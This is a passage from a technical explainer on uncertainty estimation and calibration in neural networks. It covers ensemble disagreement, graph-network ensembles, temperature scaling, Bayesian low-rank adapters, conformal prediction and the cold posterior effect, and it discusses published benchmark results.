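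An ensemble's predictions can be pooled by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling. The reducible loss then divides into two parts:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

The first bracket is the visible part, or spread. It depends only on how far the members differ from their pooled prediction, so it is zero when they all agree. The second bracket is the invisible part, the error that remains after pooling. In the third case above, each network has a loss of 3.32 bits on the malignant lesion, and so does the pool. If a perfect model could have identified the lesion with certainty, all 3.32 bits are reducible and none are visible.

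Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in 72 comparisons of public models, using web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data. In three families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, the members of an ensemble differ only in their random seeds. Other comparisons paired reruns, different training recipes, or similar-sized models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The largest comparison paired two 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also trained small models that read text one character at a time.

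As the number of parameters N grows, the visible part shrinks roughly as N^−γ and the invisible part roughly as N^−α. A larger γ or α means a faster decrease.

| Family | Visible exponent γ | Invisible exponent α | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
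| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

For Delphi, these exponents mean that a tenfold increase in model size leaves 63% of the visible part but only 47% of the invisible part. Disagreement shrinks as models grow, as Kirsch found, but it makes up a growing share of the reducible loss. Most of that loss is still projected to be invisible at a trillion parameters. The exponents are somewhat sensitive to the choice of models, because including the two smallest Pythia sizes lowers that family's γ from 0.200 to 0.138.

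Surprisingly, disagreement between seeds in the character-level models hardly changed once training had passed about 25 bytes of text per parameter. A posterior should keep narrowing as data is added, so this disagreement is a doubtful substitute for the posterior's width.

Rewarding disagreement directly did not help much either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one member of a pair with such a reward, the spread more than doubled, but 93–106% of the increase came from the members getting worse.

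### What depends on the loss floor

Nobody knows E's true value. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits) by fitting their power laws to the measured losses. The fit also gave a plausible range starting at 0.260, which they capped at 0.334, the lowest loss any model they tested had achieved on the same text.

The spread and its exponent do not depend on this estimate, but the visible share does. The measured Delphi losses and spreads give the following shares under different floors:

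| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Visible share at 447 million parameters | Visible share at 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share barely grows with size at the bottom of the plausible range, and below about 0.20 it falls. The turning points for the other public families lie between 0.14 and 0.20, so the direction of the trend is fairly secure if the estimated range is right. Its steepness is much less certain. The range assumes that the invisible part follows a power law, but the data fit about equally well if the total reducible loss follows one instead.

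### Members that share their training

A cheaper alternative to a full ensemble trains one model part of the way, then makes copies and continues training each on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with character-level models. If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, the fraction of the independent-seed spread that disappears is approximately

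0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Splitting halfway through loses about 63% of the spread, and splitting with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%.

Pairs of low-rank adapters added to a model at 62.5% of its training had a quarter to half the spread of pairs of full copies split at the same point, and those copies had already lost most of their own. A posterior over an adapter, the usual choice for large language models, therefore probably misses most of the disagreement between separately trained models.

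The experiment was limited to models with at most 170 million parameters. Its adapters continued ordinary training on the same kind of text, whereas engineers usually use adapters to teach a model a new task. The adapters also used different optimiser settings from the full copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite work that found good diversity in adapter ensembles for classification, though the baseline in that work also shared a pre-trained model.

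### Ensembles that barely disagree

In graph neural networks, the disagreement between ensemble members can almost vanish even when they train separately. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five networks on eight data sets. In computer vision, an ensemble typically gives the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network does. In their tests, the gain was under 1% on graph classification and usually about 5% on regression. Ensembles of ten did no better, and the gain stayed below 3% when the test data differed from the training data.

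The worst result came from predicting traffic speeds on a road network. Vieira and colleagues scored each method by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A baseline that predicted the same average and spread for every road scored 1.37. The ensemble scored 2.39, little better than a single network's 2.51, because its members were overconfident in the same places. A Gaussian process, a statistical model well suited to smooth signals on a graph, scored 0.98, so better uncertainty estimates were possible.

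The members had not converged to the same weights, since averaging their weights into one network generally made it worse. They had found different weights for nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues trace this to the way graph networks combine information from neighbouring nodes, which makes predictions change gradually across the graph. All the members fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there, and smoothness prevents them from diverging much in between. If they fit the labels exactly,

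total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ limits how much predictions vary between neighbouring nodes, E_min is the least variation needed to fit the labels, and λ is large when the unlabelled nodes are well connected to the labelled ones. This kind of agreement comes from the architecture and is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

A Bayesian graph network trained by variational inference scored 1.32 on the traffic data, which Vieira and colleagues take as a sign that the failure is specific to ensembles. The network clearly beat the ensemble, but its margin over the trivial baseline was smaller than the variation between its own runs.

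### The argument that the estimates are incomplete

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that such failures are to be expected. Their first argument concerns systematic error. A regression network that predicts both a value and a noise level learns the noise from its own misses, so

learned noise variance ≈ true noise variance + (systematic error)²

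If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5 too low, the estimated noise variance is about 0.26 and the members don't disagree, so the model's error is counted as noise. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on a synthetic curve whose left side had rapid wiggles and almost no noise. Their ensemble smoothed over the wiggles, so its predictions there were wrong, but it assigned that region high data uncertainty and low model uncertainty.

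Their second argument is that ensemble members usually train on the same data. The spread of the members' predictions reflects random starting weights and the order of the examples, but not how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To measure both sources of variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets and trained 10 networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of 10 captured only the part due to training randomness. The other methods they tested, including Bayesian ones, also underestimated the full variance. They recommend treating any estimate of model uncertainty as a lower bound.

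*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) adds distribution shift to the sources of uncertainty. Most methods are calibrated only for data like the training data, so whether their uncertainty rises under a shift depends on the method.

### Whether a partial signal can still rank cases

Defenders of ensembles can accept much of this. A hospital deciding which scans a radiologist should check first only needs to rank them correctly, and uncertainty estimates that are too low for every scan can still do that.

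Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the most direct support. They retrained ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data and split the resulting mutual information into parts due to training randomness and to the data sample. Training randomness accounted for the larger part in all four tasks. Ordinary ensembles gave values close to that part and ranked test cases almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

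How much the ensemble left out depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the data part was only 11% as large as the training part. On a skin-lesion task with 900 images, it was 66% as large, so the ensemble missed a substantial amount on the kind of small medical data set where doctors would want a warning. The theory connecting this estimate to the Bayesian one also assumes that some setting of the weights is exactly right, which excludes the systematic errors that Jiménez and colleagues describe in their first argument. The high correlations show that ensembles measure training randomness well, but not how that randomness relates to actual mistakes.

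Ravanbakhsh and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by estimating the members' reducible loss at individual positions in a text. They used the distance between the members' predictions and those of a stronger reference model as the estimate. At the largest public-model sizes, the spread accounted for 27–54% of the variation in this distance, while the entropy of a single model's prediction accounted for 10–27%. But for the character-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The reference is also a language model, and for Qwen and Delphi it comes from the same family as the members, so mistakes it shares with them are not counted as errors.

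A split that ranks well may still not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues tested how well each part identified images from classes left out of training, where model uncertainty should have the advantage. Detection improved as the networks grew, even though the disagreement's share fell. However, the estimate of data uncertainty often detected these images better than the disagreement did. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* reports that existing estimators perform little better than chance when the data contain substantial ambiguity.

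Ranking by disagreement also does not give a threshold that works across models. Delphi's spread nearly halved as the model grew from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters, so a cut-off chosen on the smaller model would probably flag fewer passages on the larger one. No cut-off above zero would flag the malignant lesion that both networks classify as benign with probability 0.9, because their disagreement is zero and the lesion ranks at the bottom.

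## Calibration and whether averaging over weights delivers it

A hospital that sends doubtful scans to a radiologist needs a cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.9 is only useful if 0.9 corresponds to a known error rate. It does when the model is calibrated, because 90% of the lesions that a calibrated model calls benign with probability 0.9 are benign.

### Measuring calibration

One prediction is not enough to check this, because a lesion is either benign or not. Researchers therefore group a model's answers by confidence, the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins, usually 15 of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

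ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 200 two-choice questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 on 100 of them and gets 75 right, and it states 0.6 on the other 100 and gets 60 right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075

Two other measures score each prediction separately. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others), summed over the possible answers and averaged over predictions. Lower is better for both, and a model's expected score is best when its predicted probabilities match the true ones.

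The table compares the model above with two others that choose the same answers but state different confidences.

| Stated confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on one hundred, 0.60 on the other | 0.075 | 0.664 | 0.450 |
| 0.675 on every answer | 0 | 0.631 | 0.439 |
| 0.75 on one hundred, 0.60 on the other | 0 | 0.618 | 0.428 |

The model in the middle row always outputs the overall success rate, 135 out of 200, as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. Similarly, if 80% of a hospital's lesions are benign, a program that ignores the scan and always outputs an 80% probability of benign is calibrated. The middle and bottom rows have the same ECE, but the bottom row has a better NLL and Brier score because its confidence separates easier questions from harder ones.

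The NLL puts no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, while the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 0.9 adds 2.3 to the NLL before averaging, and one at 0.999 adds 6.9, but no answer can add more than 2 to the Brier score. A few extremely confident mistakes can therefore greatly increase a model's NLL and barely affect its Brier score. Always answering 50/50 on two-choice questions gives an NLL of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.5, so a model that does worse than this would improve by answering 50/50 every time.

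### Why averaging should give calibrated predictions

There is a theorem behind the claim that Bayesian predictions are calibrated. Suppose that nature draws the right weights from the prior, and then draws the training data and the new answer from the likelihood with those weights. The exact Bayesian model average is then the true probability of the answer y, given the training data and the new input. Grouping cases by that probability cannot introduce a bias, so

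P(y is true | the model states probability c) = c

If 1,000 hospitals have training data that all lead to the posterior 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the toy networks A, B and C, and the prior and likelihood correctly describe how these hospitals arose, then A is the right network in about 500 of them, B in 300 and C in 200. Each hospital sees a lesion that A, B and C give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 of being benign. The expected number of benign lesions is 475 + 270 + 20 = 765, which matches the Bayesian average of 0.765. An engineer who kept only network A would state 0.95 in every hospital and be badly overconfident.

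The guarantee holds on average over the hospitals, so the model can be miscalibrated at any one of them. At hospitals where C is the right network, lesions like this one are benign only 10% of the time, but the model still gives a 0.765 probability that they are benign. Even a model that ignored its training data and averaged over the prior would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee informative predictions.

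The result holds even when the new scans don't resemble the training scans, as long as the same weights govern the answers for both and the choice of new scans carries no extra information about those weights. This is the theoretical basis for expecting Bayesian methods to stay calibrated under distribution shift.

The theorem's premises are much harder to satisfy. Engineers usually choose a Gaussian prior over weights for convenience, and have no reason to think that the true weights are drawn from it. The likelihood can also be wrong, for example if doctors mislabelled some of the scans in a way the model does not allow for. The theorem applies to the exact posterior, so an approximation that misses a network like C loses the guarantee. A posterior over an adapter also treats the pre-trained weights as fixed.

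Whether practical methods are calibrated is therefore a question for experiments.

### Earlier benchmarks

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared a few Bayesian methods on shifted data. Deep ensembles did best and variational inference did worst, according to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023). Many tests from that period created shifts artificially by adding noise or blur to photographs. Seligmann and colleagues instead used six data sets with shifts from real applications, such as animal photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from different years and product reviews by new reviewers.

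They also removed the absolute value from the ECE so that the sign shows the direction of the error, with a negative value meaning overconfidence. The 200 answers above would score −0.075.

On the three image classification tasks, every kind of ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than any approximation built around a single trained network. But the ensembles were mainly less confident, which only helps if the original model was overconfident. When the models were already fairly well calibrated, ensembling tended to make them underconfident. Ensembles are less confident partly because the highest probability in an averaged prediction can never exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities.

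For text, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, and found that ensembling it brought almost no benefit. They suspected that the ensemble members stayed close together because they all started from the same pre-trained weights. The same difficulty arises with adapters.

### Temperature scaling, the simple competitor

Any claim for Bayesian calibration has to compete with temperature scaling, which needs only an ordinary trained model and some held-out examples with known answers. A classifier gives each answer a raw score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

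p(answer i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Ordinary models use T = 1. A larger T makes every prediction less confident, and the engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out examples.

In the 200-answer example, T = 2 turns 0.9 into exactly 0.75, which fixes the overconfident group. It also turns 0.6 into 0.55, even though that group was already calibrated. The ECE falls from 0.075 to about 0.025, and no single T can bring it to zero.

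Temperature scaling does not change which answer ranks first, so it does not affect accuracy. On two-choice questions, it also cannot change how cases rank by uncertainty. If network A assigns a probability of 0.95 to its answer on each of two scans, the two probabilities remain equal at every temperature, even if networks B and C agree with A on one scan and C gives the opposite answer on the other. A Bayesian average over the networks can give the two scans different probabilities, which is its main potential advantage.

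### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on current language models. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 text models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and three Qwen3-VL models, which also accept images. All used rank-8 adapters, and most runs took 5,000 training steps. The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten adapters, and four methods that put a posterior over the adapter: Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization. The sampling methods averaged ten samples per prediction, and the reported scores are averaged over four random seeds.

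The benchmark's tasks include the science and common-sense questions used in earlier papers, logic circuits, yes/no questions about radiology images, and a new task of matching a plotted curve to its formula. Samplawski and colleagues added tasks because many of the old ones leave little to learn. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions only from 91.2% to 91.8%, but it raised a similar-sized model's accuracy on the formula task from 67.3% to 96.6%. When a model already answers most questions correctly, a Bayesian adapter mostly just adjusts its confidence, and this takes a lot of computation.

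On OpenBookQA, one of the older sets of science questions, temperature scaling and the Bayesian methods nearly tied. With the 8-billion-weight model, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 5.6% and an NLL of 0.350. Temperature scaling reduced these to 3.3% and 0.221, and BLoB to 3.3% and 0.217. ScalaBL did slightly better, with 2.6% and 0.210. Most of the benchmark's team had also worked on ScalaBL, so they had no obvious motive to make temperature scaling look good.

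#### Small and large training sets

To vary the amount of data, the researchers used Winogrande, a set of two-choice questions about what a blank in a sentence refers to. Each cell below gives the NLL followed by the Brier score for the 8-billion-weight model.

| Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.030 / 0.537 | 0.636 / 0.413 | 0.722 / 0.390 | 0.652 / 0.459 |
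| 640 | 2.614 / 0.459 | 0.583 / 0.366 | 0.613 / 0.341 | 0.605 / 0.414 |
| 2,558 | 1.415 / 0.350 | 0.516 / 0.300 | 0.439 / 0.259 | 0.466 / 0.300 |
| 10,234 | 0.362 / 0.214 | 0.369 / 0.216 | 0.356 / 0.218 | 0.338 / 0.206 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce. This is clearly true compared with ordinary fine-tuning, whose NLL with 160 examples is far worse than a coin flip's. With 10,234 examples, the advantage is almost gone.

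The comparison with temperature scaling is less clear. Temperature scaling has the lowest NLL at the two smallest sizes, but BLoB has a lower Brier score and higher accuracy (73.9% against 71.7% with 160 examples). BLoB's NLL is probably higher because it still makes some extremely confident mistakes, which NLL penalizes heavily. With 160 examples, its NLL is worse than if it had always answered 50/50.

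Temperature scaling also had a large data advantage, because it fitted its one number on 30,164 labelled validation examples, nearly 200 times as many as the smallest training set. Anyone with that many labelled examples would train on most of them. Far fewer should be enough to fit one number, but the experiment does not show how well temperature scaling works when labels are scarce, which is when a Bayesian adapter should help. Despite this advantage, its ECE was 13.2% with 160 training examples. The validation questions came from a part of the collection that the smaller training sets left out, and they may have been easier than the test questions.

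The smallest model shows that a model can be well calibrated without being accurate. With 160 training examples, BLoB had an ECE of only 2.0%, against 40.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. But its accuracy was 50.2% and its NLL was 0.694, about what it would get by always assigning 50% probability to each of two answers. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate, at 55.5%.

#### Noisy medical images

The radiology test used SLAKE, a collection of medical images with questions such as whether the picture contains a liver. The researchers trained on clean images and added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

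Every method became much less accurate. At the highest noise level, the ordinarily fine-tuned model remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident in theirs. Temperature scaling again did about as well as these Bayesian methods.

This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is dangerous on degraded images. It is weaker evidence that the other methods detect the degradation, because the measure was the average uncertainty of the wrong answers alone. A method that assigned high uncertainty to every answer would score well. To be useful to a radiologist, the uncertainty also has to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

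#### Choosing what to label

The best result for Bayesian adapters came from active learning on the formula task. The model started with ten labelled examples. In each round, the researchers trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 random unlabelled examples, and labelled the ten with the highest scores. The sampling methods scored examples by disagreement between samples, and the single-prediction methods by the entropy of their prediction.

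All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower NLL than the single-prediction methods, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL avoids overfitting small training sets because it has few random quantities. If so, the gain may have little to do with choosing better examples. Each method learned from the examples it selected, so the result cannot separate the effect of selection from that of learning. With the full 10,000 training examples, ScalaBL's NLL on this task was 0.141, worse than ordinary fine-tuning's 0.092.

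#### Time and memory

Ten samples require ten runs of the whole network, because a change in the adapter affects the calculations in every later layer. By comparison, temperature scaling adds one division per score. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that BLoB took about ten times as long to evaluate as an ordinary adapter on an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

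Memory was a smaller problem in the benchmark. The samples run one after another, so most methods had about the same peak memory use as ordinary fine-tuning. Laplace-LoRA needed much more memory, and its use grew quickly with model size. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set.

### What Bayesian-LoRA's 84% reduction is measured against

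Other papers report much larger gains. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, put a flexible distribution over small matrices that generate the adapter's weights, and averaged four samples per prediction. They report reducing ECE by up to 84% and NLL by up to 76%.

Both figures are relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The 84% is for the small version of Winogrande with Llama-2-7B, where the ECE fell from 30.8% to 4.9%. Lin and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which changes the comparison considerably. The cells give the ECE in percent, followed by the NLL.

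| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 30.8 / 2.75 | 12.8 / 0.68 | 4.9 / 0.79 |
| Winogrande, medium | 24.9 / 2.43 | 6.3 / 0.58 | 3.0 / 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 26.1 / 1.64 | 4.6 / 0.90 | 9.2 / 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 8.9 / 0.54 | 4.7 / 0.43 | 5.3 / 0.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 / 0.71 | 7.2 / 0.67 | 5.7 / 0.49 |
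| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 7.4 / 0.43 | 2.5 / 0.35 | 2.1 / 0.29 |

The average ECE over the six tasks is 18.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, 6.4% for temperature scaling and 5.0% for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, therefore achieves about nine-tenths of the reduction that Bayesian-LoRA does. Laplace-LoRA, an older method, has the lowest average, at 4.8%. Bayesian-LoRA was the most accurate method on five of the six tasks, which probably explains some of its advantage in NLL.

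The headline result also looks weaker when measured by NLL. Small Winogrande has two choices per question, so assigning each a probability of 0.5 would give an NLL of 0.693. Bayesian-LoRA's NLL is worse, at 0.79, despite its low ECE.

The baselines are not perfectly matched either. On small Winogrande, accuracy is 68.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 67.0% for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the two results must come from different training runs. Bayesian-LoRA is also sensitive to its settings. On medium Winogrande, its ECE ranged from 3.7% to 12.3% across the combinations of learning rate and weight decay that Lin and colleagues shortlisted. That range is wider than the gap between their method and temperature scaling.

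A check on OpenBookQA supports the Bayesian explanation. When Lin and colleagues shrank the posterior almost to a point and removed the component that makes its shape flexible, the ECE rose from 5.7% to 9.8%, the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement therefore depends on the distribution, not just on how the method arranges the adapter's weights.

The case for Bayesian-LoRA is stronger under distribution shift. The researchers trained models on OpenBookQA and tested them on computer science, engineering, law and health questions. The average ECE over the four subjects was 35.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 18.2% for temperature scaling and 15.2% for Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on every subject except engineering, but temperature scaling's results varied by about five points between runs. An ECE of 15% is still poor, and on the law questions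 Bayesian-LoRA's NLL was 1.42, slightly worse than the 1.39 from giving four answers equal probability.

On mathematics problems, temperature scaling helped much less. With a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, it reduced the ECE from 12.2% to 10.7%, while Bayesian-LoRA reached 5.8%. The 76% reduction in NLL comes from this test. These scores measure how well calibrated the model is when predicting the next word of its written working, so its confidence in the final answer could still be poorly calibrated.

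DALorRA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives each component of an adapter a random on/off switch and learns how often it should be on. This adds only 520 trainable numbers to the 8-billion-weight Llama model. On yes/no questions, it reduced the ECE from 8.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 1.8%, and it had the best or second-best ECE in nine of ten settings. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with temperature scaling, which fits a single number, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement that simpler method would have achieved.

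They also replaced the random switches with their average settings and ran the network once. Calibration was still competitive, so some of the benefit must come from how the method trains the adapter rather than from averaging predictions.

### What each method assumes and guarantees

Conformal prediction, a third option, returns a set of answers instead of a probability and works with any model. The engineer scores each of a set of held-out examples with known answers as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For 90% coverage with 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new prediction includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

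If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. A scan with a 0.765 probability of being benign gets both "benign" and "malignant", and one with a 0.95 probability gets only "benign".

The guarantee assumes that the new case and the 99 held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong, though its sets may then be too large to be useful. But 90% is an average over all cases, so coverage could be 95% for three-quarters of patients and 75% for the rest.

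| | Temperature scaling | Conformal prediction | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main premises | Held-out cases resemble new ones, and one number can correct the errors | Held-out and new cases are exchangeable | The prior, the likelihood and the posterior are right |
| Extra labelled data | Yes | Yes | None in principle |
| Guarantee if the premises hold | Approximate calibration with enough held-out data | The set contains the right answer at the chosen rate or better | Exact calibration, averaged over the prior |
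| If the kind of input changes | The fitted number may no longer suit | The coverage guarantee fails | The guarantee survives if the model is still right |
| Extra computation per prediction | Almost none | Almost none | Usually one run of the network per sample |

Bayesian averaging offers the strongest guarantee, but its assumptions are the hardest to check. An engineer can collect held-out scans from the same hospital and have some confidence that they resemble next week's, but no comparable check can establish that a prior over millions of adapter weights is right. Seligmann and colleagues also note that earlier work found problems with Bayesian averaging under some changes of input, which is where its guarantee should be most valuable.

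An engineer can combine these methods by computing a Bayesian average, applying temperature scaling to it, and building conformal sets from the result. Fitting to held-out data corrects the overall level of confidence, so averaging only has to rank the doubtful cases better than a single network does. A fair test would apply temperature scaling to both the Bayesian average and the single network, but Samplawski and colleagues applied it only to the ordinary adapter.

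## When the prior or the model is wrong

Bayesian averaging guarantees calibrated predictions only if the prior and the likelihood match how the data arose. Statisticians call a mismatch misspecification. It occurs, for example, when every member of an ensemble smooths over a real fluctuation, or when a network has a badly chosen prior. Engineers mostly choose priors for convenience, so the prior is an obvious place to look for misspecification.

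### What a Gaussian prior on weights implies

The usual prior draws every weight independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero. The architecture turns this distribution over weights into a distribution over functions, which can strongly favour some functions over others even though the prior treats all weights alike.

Suppose a two-class classifier's output score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior centred on zero. If each weight has a variance of 1, the score has a standard deviation of 10. A score further than 4.6 from zero gives one class a probability above 99%, so about 65% of the networks drawn from this prior are almost certain of the answer before seeing any data. With a variance of 1/100 per weight, the score has a standard deviation of 1 and practically none of the networks are that certain. The weights alone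 don't show which prior is more sensible.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, from a Gaussian prior with variance 1. They ran the sampled networks on the CIFAR-10 training photographs, which belong to ten classes. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every photograph. Different networks favoured different classes, so their average looked uniform, which hid the problem. Using this prior amounts to believing that nearly all photographs show the same kind of thing, without knowing which kind.

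Data can override a bad prior, and changing the prior may also matter less than expected. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) varied the width of the Gaussian prior for the same architecture. The width completely determined the networks' confidence before training but had almost no effect on it afterwards.

### The cold posterior

A cold posterior is narrower than the one Bayes' rule prescribes. It raises the posterior to a power and rescales it:

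p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T), with T < 1

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable setting of the weights. This temperature is different from the one in temperature scaling, which does not change the weights.

In the toy example, networks A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 these become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the average probability that the lesion is benign rises from 0.765 to 0.849. At T = 0.1, A's probability is 0.994 and the average is 0.95, the same as if the engineer had kept only A.

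Cooling to T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting each training example ten times and narrowing the prior. This should make predictions worse on average if the prior, the likelihood and the approximation are all correct, so if predictions improve, at least one of the three is wrong. Cooling also reduces the disagreement between candidates, which is what Bayesian methods are supposed to contribute.

Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling greatly improved predictions when they sampled weights for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for a small network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network from ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it improved markedly below T = 0.1 and still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

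They also looked through earlier papers and found none in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at T = 1. Several had cooled the posterior without drawing attention to it, and one had done so because of a programming mistake.

Wenzel and colleagues then tried to find the cause. On small networks with data generated from the prior itself, T = 1 was best, as theory predicts, and their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Changing the batch size or the width of the prior did not remove the effect on ResNet-20. They considered the prior the most likely cause, and questioned the value of better approximations to a posterior that gives poor predictions.

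### Sampling almost exactly

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) checked this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips to sample the posterior as accurately as they could. On CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps and an hour. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, compared with 500 for their ordinary network.

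Nobody can prove that such a sampler has covered the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that independent runs gave similar predictions for most test images, although some individual weights had clearly not mixed. The samples are therefore nearly exact for prediction.

At T = 1, the near-exact average had better accuracy and likelihood than ordinary training and large deep ensembles on both image collections and on the film reviews. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy on the normal test images and on versions corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects. The last column shows how often each method chose the same class as the near-exact average on normal images. For near-exact sampling itself, this is the agreement between one run and the other two.

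| Method | Normal images | Corrupted images | Same choice as near-exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

A deep ensemble is thus closer to the true Bayesian average than mean-field inference is, even though only mean-field inference was designed to approximate that average.

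The main difference from the earlier experiment was data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly flipped and shifted versions of each image. Izmailov and colleagues left it out because it has no clear meaning as a likelihood. They then ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code with and without it, using two ways of normalising the signals inside the network:

| Setting | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
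|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response normalisation, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helps with augmentation and hurts without it. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artifact of augmentation.

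This supports the theory more than the practice. Engineers use augmentation because it works, and with it Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-20 reached 92.2%, higher than the near-exact average without it. However, the two experiments used slightly different networks, and the ordinary one was trained on more images.

### Rival explanations

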